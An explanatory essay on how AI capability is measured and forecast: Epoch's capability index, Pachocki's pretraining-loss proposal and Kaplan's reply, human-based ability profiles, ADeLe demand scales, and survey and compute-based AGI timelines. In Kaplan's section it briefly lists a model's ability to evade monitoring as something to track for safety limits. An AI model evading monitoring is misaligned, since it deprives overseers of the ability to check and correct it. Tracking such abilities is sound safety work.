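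The estimates are also somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with a likely range of about 151.5 to 158.4, so small leads, such as Astra's two points over Claude Fable 5.1, may mean very little.

A single capability number can also be a compromise between a model's abilities in different subjects. Suppose there are two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in coding, both with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2. One model scores 50% in mathematics and 73% in coding, while another does the reverse. Each model's results would put it at 155 on one test and 160 on the other, and the index would give both about 157. Yet a programmer would have good reason to choose the first model, and a mathematician the second.

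Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for such differences in a 2025 article, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first principal component captured what the benchmarks had in common, and the second mainly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others. Claude models were relatively good at long tasks with software tools and relatively weak at mathematics and work with images. This pattern may reflect what Anthropic trains its models to do rather than a lasting division between kinds of intelligence.

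Epoch found a larger difference in November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. One research group's work is a narrow sample of jobs, and grading reports by hand requires more judgement than grading mathematics answers. Still, an employer who relied on the index alone would have wrongly expected the two models to be equally useful for Epoch's tasks.

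### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that anyone who wants to understand progress in AI should follow a different single number, a measure of how well models predict text, which requires no exam questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to compress a very large body of data. This is close to the claim that a single cause drives all the scores. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a program that can guess what comes next needs to store only the parts it would get wrong.

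The measure is pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for each token (a word or part of a word) in a long text that the model hasn't seen, and average the results:

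loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the negative natural logs are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.46. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 4.3, which is equivalent to choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. Jelinek's group at IBM had used perplexity to compare the difficulty of different speech tasks. Pachocki uses it to compare models on the same text.

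He wants AI developers to adopt shared safety limits based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring what their models do. As a first step, he published the losses of OpenAI's own models. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. An employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, said in a personal post that loss was a much better basis for limits than computing power. Much of the recent progress seems to have come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power alone would miss.

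Small differences in loss between models compound over long texts. GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 and GPT-4.5 about 0.876, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. GPT-4.5 therefore typically gives the correct token a probability about 3% higher. This advantage multiplies with every token, so over a program of 1,000 tokens, GPT-4.5 gives the correct text more than a trillion times the probability that GPT-4o does. Nobody can tell from these losses what the better model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

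### Did pretraining speed up sevenfold?

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for METR two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own software. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterward. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the calculation, so the steeper line doesn't depend on it.

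The exact factor of seven is uncertain because a bent line has about four adjustable numbers, which is a lot for 13 points. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might come from how OpenAI took its measurements. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its set of test data is small.

The way models divide text into tokens may distort the loss figures. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not allow for this. Suppose a file contains 1,000 tokens under the old method and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If the new method divides the file into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the loss per token rises to 1.00. Left uncorrected, this change would make progress before 2026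 look slower than it was and exaggerate the later acceleration. It couldn't produce the steep fall in 2026 by itself, because GPT-4o came out in 2024. Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes, as HELM does for its text-prediction tasks.

The choice of test data is a more serious difficulty. Raschka points out that AI companies still have to work out how much code to include in training. A company that included more would probably get a lower loss on code without a similar improvement on poems or court judgments. OpenAI could check this by publishing losses for several kinds of text. Until then, the figures are good evidence that its newest models predict code much better than earlier ones, but weaker evidence that everything they learn in pretraining improved at the same rate.

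The two single-number measures also show progress speeding up at different times. The best score on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and Epoch AI notes that growth in the length of tasks models can complete, as measured by METR, also sped up later that year. OpenAI's pretraining loss didn't begin its steep fall for almost two more years. Mowshowitz observes that this loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so he attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to what happened after pretraining.

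### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The main one is that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. His comparison of four OpenAI models, as oaoage reports it, makes the point:

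| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

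The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The explainer *Epoch AI* describes this version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, and outsiders can't fully check them. Anthropic was also using this private measure to judge a competitor's models. But gaps of 12 and 15.5 points are large. It is not surprising that o1 and o3 were far better at solving problems, since OpenAI had trained these reasoning models with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step.

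The comparison refutes the idea that pretraining loss alone determines what a model can do, but not Pachocki's broader view that later training only harnesses what a model learned in pretraining. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so the table doesn't show how well it would have done with o3's training. A fairer test would give models with different losses the same reinforcement learning. If the models with lower losses always performed better afterward, loss would be a good measure of a model's potential, though still a poor guide to what the finished product can do.

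Kaplan's second objection is that developers could change the loss without changing what matters, such as by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. His third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. The second objection also applies to benchmarks, since companies can train for those too. The third applies only if loss is the sole limit, and Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both men therefore favor using several measures, and they disagree mainly about how prominent loss should be.

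The two companies' curves can't yet show which company is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own code and only the slopes are comparable. Measuring both companies' models on the same text would solve this, but if the companies published the text, future models might learn it in training. An outside body would have to keep it secret and run the test, as DARPA's organisers did with speech recordings in the common task method.

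### Do models have a human pattern of abilities?

Even if scores on all tests of AI were perfectly correlated, the models might not resemble people. Factor analysis subtracts the average score on each test, so it can't show which abilities are high and which are low. If every model gained 40 points in mathematics and lost 40 in handling objects, the models could be far better than people at mathematics and far worse at handling objects, but the correlations and the strength of the general factor would stay the same.

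The same is true of the index and of pretraining loss. A person could take the benchmarks and be placed on Epoch's scale, but a score equal to a model's wouldn't show that the two were good at the same things. A human programmer and a model might get the same total by answering different questions correctly.

The structure of abilities in AI systems only partly matches the human one in the comparisons researchers have made. Psychologists treat knowledge of particular subjects and skill in reading and writing as separate broad abilities in people. Ilić and Gignac found that the two merged into a single factor in language models. That is plausible for systems that learn nearly everything from text, though it may also be due to the tests, which required models to read every question. Ilić and Gignac also left open whether the models had shown intelligence or only achievement, as a student may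 do well in an exam after seeing similar questions.

The tests cover only some human abilities. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial reasoning, and they note that no standard test existed for comparing the short-term memory of language models and people. Burnell and colleagues suggest that HELM may have produced three factors because its tasks required only three abilities. None of the three factor-analysis studies included a robot, so no one could have predicted from their results that a model as good at mathematics as GPT-6 Astra would fail to unscrew a bottle cap.

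## How is a profile of abilities measured?

To measure a capability profile, researchers usually choose a list of abilities, test each one separately and compare the results with some standard, often a human one. The studies of correlations worked in the other direction, starting from test scores and looking for the abilities behind them. Researchers who start from a list have to decide which abilities to include, how to score them and which people to use for comparison, and different groups have made different choices.

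### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that one standard version has 16 broad abilities, of which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, including touch and smell. They made ten domains from the rest and gave each of them 10 points. A system with all 100 points would match a well-educated adult and count as AGI. Two earlier OpenAI models got these scores:

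| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In the reasoning domain, a system can earn four points for finding the rule behind a set of examples, two for deduction, two for working out what other people know, one for planning and one for discovering an unstated rule from feedback. In one question about what other people know, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket. The chips inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know this. GPT-5 scored seven of the ten points, losing two on finding rules and one on learning from feedback.

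A system earns points for storing memories by remembering things such as the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it the day before. GPT-5 scored zero. Engineers can compensate by giving a model a long record of earlier work to reread. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning the use of strengths in some abilities to make up for weaknesses in others. They warn that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

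The paper describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same system different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that graders also have to decide how to adapt human tests for machines and what memory a system may use. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, show how much the choice of memory can matter.

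GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics, so Astra couldn't score higher there, although it can solve far harder problems. The total can show how much AI lacks, but not how far it surpasses people. Nobody seems to have published a total for Astra or any other model from late 2026. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* used the 2025 scores in November.

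### How the average changes the verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead, since a system might score 90% and still be unable to form lasting memories. They recommend reporting the whole profile. But people often want one number, and which system looks better can depend on how the scores are averaged. Suppose an uneven system scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1 on three abilities, and an even one scores 0.6 on all three.

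| Rule | Calculation for the uneven system | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.1) / 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1/1.0 + 1/1.0 + 1/0.1) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The uneven system is ahead under the arithmetic mean and behind under the other three rules, even though no rule favours any particular ability.

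Which rule makes sense depends on how the work combines the abilities. Suppose there are 30 jobs that each need only one of the three abilities, ten jobs per ability. The uneven system does 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 jobs, or 70%, which is the arithmetic mean of its scores, while the even system does 18. If every job instead needs all three abilities, one after another, the uneven system's chance of finishing a job is 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.1, or 10%, so it does about three. The even system's chance is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so it does six or seven.

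Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence needs its abilities together, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. The paper therefore uses a whole family of averages:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Each *s* is the score for one ability, and *n* is the number of abilities. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and with *p* = −1 the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* becomes a very large negative number. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 to get a coherence score, which is high only if a system also does well at the lower, stricter values of *p*.

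Fourati calculates that GPT-5's arithmetic mean across the ten domains is 58%, one point more than in the table above, but that its coherence score is only 24%. GPT-4's arithmetic mean is 27% and its coherence score is 7%. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by just three points, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to more than 50%.

That 16% depends heavily on how GPT-5's zero for storing memories is handled. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should make the whole mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with a tiny number, and 16% is the result if that number is a millionth of full marks. If it were 1% of full marks, the geometric mean would be about 39%. The test awards only whole points, so it can't show which number is right.

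Fourati also cites as support that 24% is fairly close to the scores of two versions of GPT-5, about 18% and 10%, on a set of visual reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. But there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to agree. GPT-5.6 later scored above 90% on the same puzzles, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and it would be odd to conclude from this that GPT-5.6 had 90% of a general intelligence.

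The objection to the arithmetic mean still holds for tasks that need every ability. But the strictest rules go too far in the other direction, because one ability can sometimes make up for another. For example, a model that can't store memories can reread its notes.

### Comparing AI with a sample of adults

At Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, drew up a different list from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. (Burnell had earlier led the factor analysis of 29 language models.) Eight of its ten faculties are basic ones: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of these. The paper proposes three stages of measurement:

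1. Examiners test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that models can't learn the answers in training, and an independent group should check them.
2. They give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone in it has at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of these people the system beats.

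A system that reasons better than 620 people in a sample of 1,000 would be at the 62nd percentile for reasoning. Tools complicate the comparison. If a system is allowed to search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory, and the people in the sample would need a search engine too for the comparison to be fair.

A system that scores just above the median on all ten faculties has a profile that would be unusual in a person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. Human abilities correlate, so the real share is higher, but many adults would still fall below the median on at least one. Percentiles stop rising once a system beats everyone in the sample, even if it keeps improving.

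The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and they are working with academic researchers to build them.

The choice of people to compare AI with can matter as much as the choice of tests. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that the comparison could be with the best person at a task, a random person or an average one. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers it unimpressive to beat randomly chosen people, because employers hire specialists for most jobs. An earlier DeepMind framework compared AI with skilled adults and set levels at the 50th and 90th percentiles of that group.

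Suppose a model drafts contracts better than 95% of adults but only 30% of lawyers. It is far above human level when compared with adults in general, but below it when compared with lawyers. A broad sample of adults is better for finding out whether a machine has the abilities of an ordinary adult, while a law firm thinking of replacing somebody needs the comparison with lawyers.

### Measuring what each question demands

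A percentile depends on who else took the test, and a percentage depends on how hard the questions were. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems by rating what each question demands. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are for kinds of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can also make it hard. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 means elementary school, level 3 high school and level 5 graduate study or beyond.

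GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, using written descriptions of the levels. On a smaller sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on. The ratings showed that some benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required several other abilities.

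To find a model's ability in natural science, the researchers keep only the questions that demand at least as much natural science as anything else. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that level was 4.3.

Llama answered 62% of these questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions to the test would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. Other models' results don't affect this figure either, whereas adding a new model to Epoch's index can change every model's score.

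Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at questions about what other people think. Only about 300 questions tested this last ability, so that result is tentative.

The researchers also trained a small program to predict, from a question's ratings, whether a particular model would answer it correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 81% of the time when the questions came from new tasks, and 75% of the time when they came from entirely new benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. A language model that the researchers trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions managed 79% on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks.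 Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the small program. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports an accuracy of about 88%, but this appears to come from the same comparison of pairs, on familiar tasks, and not to be the share of answers that the program predicted correctly.

These predictions are good evidence that a profile contains information that an overall score lacks, since an overall score gives every question the same chance of success. They are weaker evidence for these 18 scales, because six of them predicted nearly as well as all 18. The developers, the ADeLe Team, say that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers check how well it predicts results.

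The ability scores are less reliable for models with very uneven abilities. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in mathematics but only 1 in natural science. It will probably fail a question that needs level 4 mathematics and level 3 science, because its science ability is too low. But the method counts this as a failure in mathematics, where the demand is higher. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab describes this problem in *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which also traces how the ADeLe scores of 21 models changed over time.

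At least one of the 21 models had passed level 5 in each of ten groups of abilities. For seven groups, the lab could also compare models with 13- and 14-year-olds, using 183 questions from an international school test. By mid-2024, the best models had outscored a student in about the top fifth of that age group in all seven. The scales have no upper limit, but the set contains no questions harder than level 5, so scores above that level are uncertain. The questions are almost too easy to measure the leading models. The tests use only text, without outside tools, and the 21 models don't include any of Anthropic's Claude models.

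The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments, published its AI capability indicators in June 2025. They rate AI on nine five-level scales, including language, problem solving and robotics. According to the ADeLe Team, experts assign these levels instead of calculating them from test results. The team considers its own method more robust but accepts that the OECD's is simpler and may be useful to policymakers. Experts can rate physical skills that have no common test, but if a rating changes, it may be hard to tell whether the AI improved or the experts changed their minds.

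### Cost, data and human help

Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as an ability, and Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it alongside their ten faculties, but their profiles otherwise leave out the resources a system uses. Adding the resources that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues listed, such as money, data, human oversight and computing power, can distinguish systems with similar scores. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for $1.87 a task, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% for $13.62, about seven times as much.

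The amount of data matters because a developer can raise performance on one task by supplying enough examples, an argument Fletcher and Khan attribute to François Chollet. Human help is easier to overlook. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) criticises a 2024 study that compared a language model working alone with doctors, some of whom could use the model. The researchers spent a lot of time refining the instructions for the model working alone, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the study compared the quality of the instructions, not of the model. This goes a little too far, since good instructions are useless without a capable model, but a hospital would need to know how much expert preparation went into the result.

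The computing power a system needs can determine whether it is usable at all. A model that needs a data centre is no help to a clinic without a reliable internet connection, even if it gives excellent answers.

The more dimensions a profile has, the less likely one system is to match or beat another on all of them, so a longer profile often makes it harder to name a winner. People also have good reasons to care about different resources. A school that buys access to a finished model needn't worry about how much text the developer used to train it, but that may be the most important number in the profile for someone who wants to build a model for a language with few written texts.

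### Do these profiles only measure likeness to people?

These profiles still largely compare AI systems with a human mind, only in more detail. Hendrycks and colleagues took their domains from research on differences between people, Burnell and colleagues rank systems against adults, and most of ADeLe's knowledge scales follow the stages of human schooling. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes far better than any person, but this ability would earn it no points on the ten-domain test.

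Human tests can also miss abilities that people take for granted. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis can't find an ability that nearly every member of a group has, because their scores on it hardly differ. For example, psychologists who study differences between adults have little reason to test whether they can unscrew a bottle cap, since almost every healthy adult can, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't get a robot to do it.

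Hendrycks and colleagues justify their choice on the grounds that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point. They expect that some human abilities won't matter for AI and that AI will have abilities people lack. Their list already includes one of these, the direct perception of text, since language models can read without looking at letters. They also judge systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they thought these revealed little about machines.

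These are good answers if the question is whether AI has reached human level, because that requires comparing AI with people. They are less convincing if the profiles are meant to measure all AI progress, because researchers who start from human abilities will probably be slow to add those that only machines have. Checking predictions, as Zhou and colleagues did, is a better way to choose the dimensions. A set of scales that correctly predicts which tasks a model will fail is useful whether or not it resembles a human mind.

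Another objection is that tests made for people may lack construct validity for machines. Roitblat notes that people who know more words tend to do better on other mental tests, so a short vocabulary test also indicates abilities it doesn't measure directly. A model's vocabulary depends on its designers' choices, so its score doesn't support the same conclusion. Scores also depend on practice. Twenty hours of practice can raise a student's score on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by 115 points, and a language model may have trained on far more practice material than any student could memorize.

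Private questions and new wordings reduce the advantage of practice, and both Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues recommend precautions of this kind. These precautions don't show that one ability is a sign of another. Some tests don't need to show this, because they measure the ability directly. A model that accurately transcribes recordings it has never heard can transcribe speech, whatever the same score would suggest about a person. But examiners who treat memory for a list of digits as a sign that a model can follow a complicated argument need evidence that the two abilities occur together in machines. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how a weakness in each of the ten faculties they list affects a system's performance in real work.

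## Why do forecasts of human-level AI disagree so widely?

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich predicted in his annual *State of AI Report* that AGI would arrive in 2027. In the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Jason Lee (2026) considers whether anyone will be able to grade that prediction and compares it with two others from the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected AI to be able to take over the coding at an AI company in 2028, and a panel of experts gave 2050 as its median date for AGI. Kokotajlo and the panel's organisers defined what they were forecasting, but Benaich didn't, although he usually grades his predictions. He counted two of his ten from the year before as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

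These forecasters probably disagree about how fast AI will improve. But even if they agreed, they could still give different dates, because they are predicting different milestones.

### Four dates from the same trends

Suppose an AI system scores 80 for mathematics, 60 for planning and 20 for handling objects. Human level is 100 for each, and each score rises by 10 points a year.

| What has to reach 100 | Calculation | Years from now |
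|---|---|---|
| The first ability | (100 − 80) / 10 | 2 |
| Two abilities out of three | (100 − 60) / 10 | 4 |
| The average of all three | (100 − 53.3) / 10 | 4.7 |
| The last ability | (100 − 20) / 10 | 8 |

Four forecasters could agree on every score and trend and still publish these four dates. The average reaches 100 after 4.7 years, when mathematics is at about 127 and handling objects is only at 67. If examiners cap each score at 100, the average can't reach 100 until every ability does, which takes 8 years.

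Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what AI would do in 2025. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The groups may have made different predictions, but their similar accuracy suggests that people can be similarly well informed about next year's AI and still put human-level AI decades apart.

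### All tasks or all jobs?

The best evidence that wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a survey of 2,778 researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted in October 2023. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which is reached when, for every job, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". Both questions came with instructions to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

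The surveys of 2016 and 2022 had asked the same two questions. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the researchers forecast that full automation of labour would become feasible 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. The gap is puzzling because jobs consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in a surgeon's job, and therefore the job itself. Full automation of labour should then be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence.

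Grace and colleagues don't know why forecasts for all tasks and all occupations differed. Before the question about all occupations, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had respondents name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of difficulties they didn't consider when asked about "every task". Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more explanations. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, and some may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

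A smaller change in the questions also had a large effect. Half the respondents got fixed probabilities and gave years, such as the year when the chance would reach 50%, while the other half got fixed years and gave probabilities. For all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

The year 2047 is where an average of many curves crosses 50%, not the typical researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the surveyors fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The choice of summary can also change the date by decades. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 but the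 mean was 2081, because a few people gave very distant dates (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025).

The 2023 forecasts are now partly out of date. Respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 22, and solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in 27. By late 2026, Genewein and colleagues listed AI results that included a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. AI had reached research mathematics in about three years, while GPT-6 Astra still couldn't get a robot to unscrew a bottle cap. The respondents predicted progress in mathematics much too late, and they also seem to have been wrong to expect house wiring to come first. Forecasters who date human-level AI by the last ability to arrive therefore have to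 predict which ability that will be.

### What a newer survey asked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel behind the 2050 date, asked experts in April and May 2026 about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much to run as human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a majority of the panel would have to agree that such a system existed.

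The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. The 2050 date applies only if it does happen, so it isn't the year with an even chance overall. Roughly,

chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events, gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier year, 2047.

This definition is easier to meet than "every task" in that it leaves out physical work and allows a higher price, but harder in that the system must be on sale and the panel must agree about it. Comparing 2050 with the 2023 survey's 2047 therefore can't show whether experts have become more or less optimistic. The panel's repeated questions are better for that. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI would affect society by 2040.

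Expertise helps less in forecasting human-level AI than in forecasting familiar events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly. Researchers who choose to work on AI may also be more optimistic about it than other people.

### Matching the brain's computing power

Some forecasters have tried to avoid choosing among abilities by asking when computers will be as powerful as a brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early estimate. In a 1998 article he started from the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement before sending signals to the brain. He reckoned that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the same work. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so it would need about

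10⁹ × 75,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ instructions a second

Moravec extended the trend in computer prices and expected affordable machines with the computing power of the human brain in the 2020s. Ten years earlier, in his book *Mind Children*, he had estimated that power at 10¹³ operations per second.

His hardware forecast was good. By 2022 a graphics card for video games could do nearly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, but a gaming computer with such a card was not as intelligent as a person. The weakest step in the calculation is the one from computing power to intelligence, because a machine may have enough computing power without anyone knowing how to program or train it.

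Ray Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, but it moves the date by only 13 years if computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, the long-run rate given by Genewein and colleagues. Kurzweil expected researchers to develop the missing software partly by studying the brain. He predicted that a machine would pass Turing's test by 2029, and he kept that date in his 2024 book.

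Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, dealt with the missing software more directly. She asked how much computation it would take to *train* a sufficiently capable system with the methods of 2020, and used six biological comparisons to guess the answer. The lowest was the computation a brain does while a person grows up:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ operations

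Cotra's highest estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI, about 10⁴¹ floating-point operations, was based on the total computation our ancestors' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She weighted each biological comparison, combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

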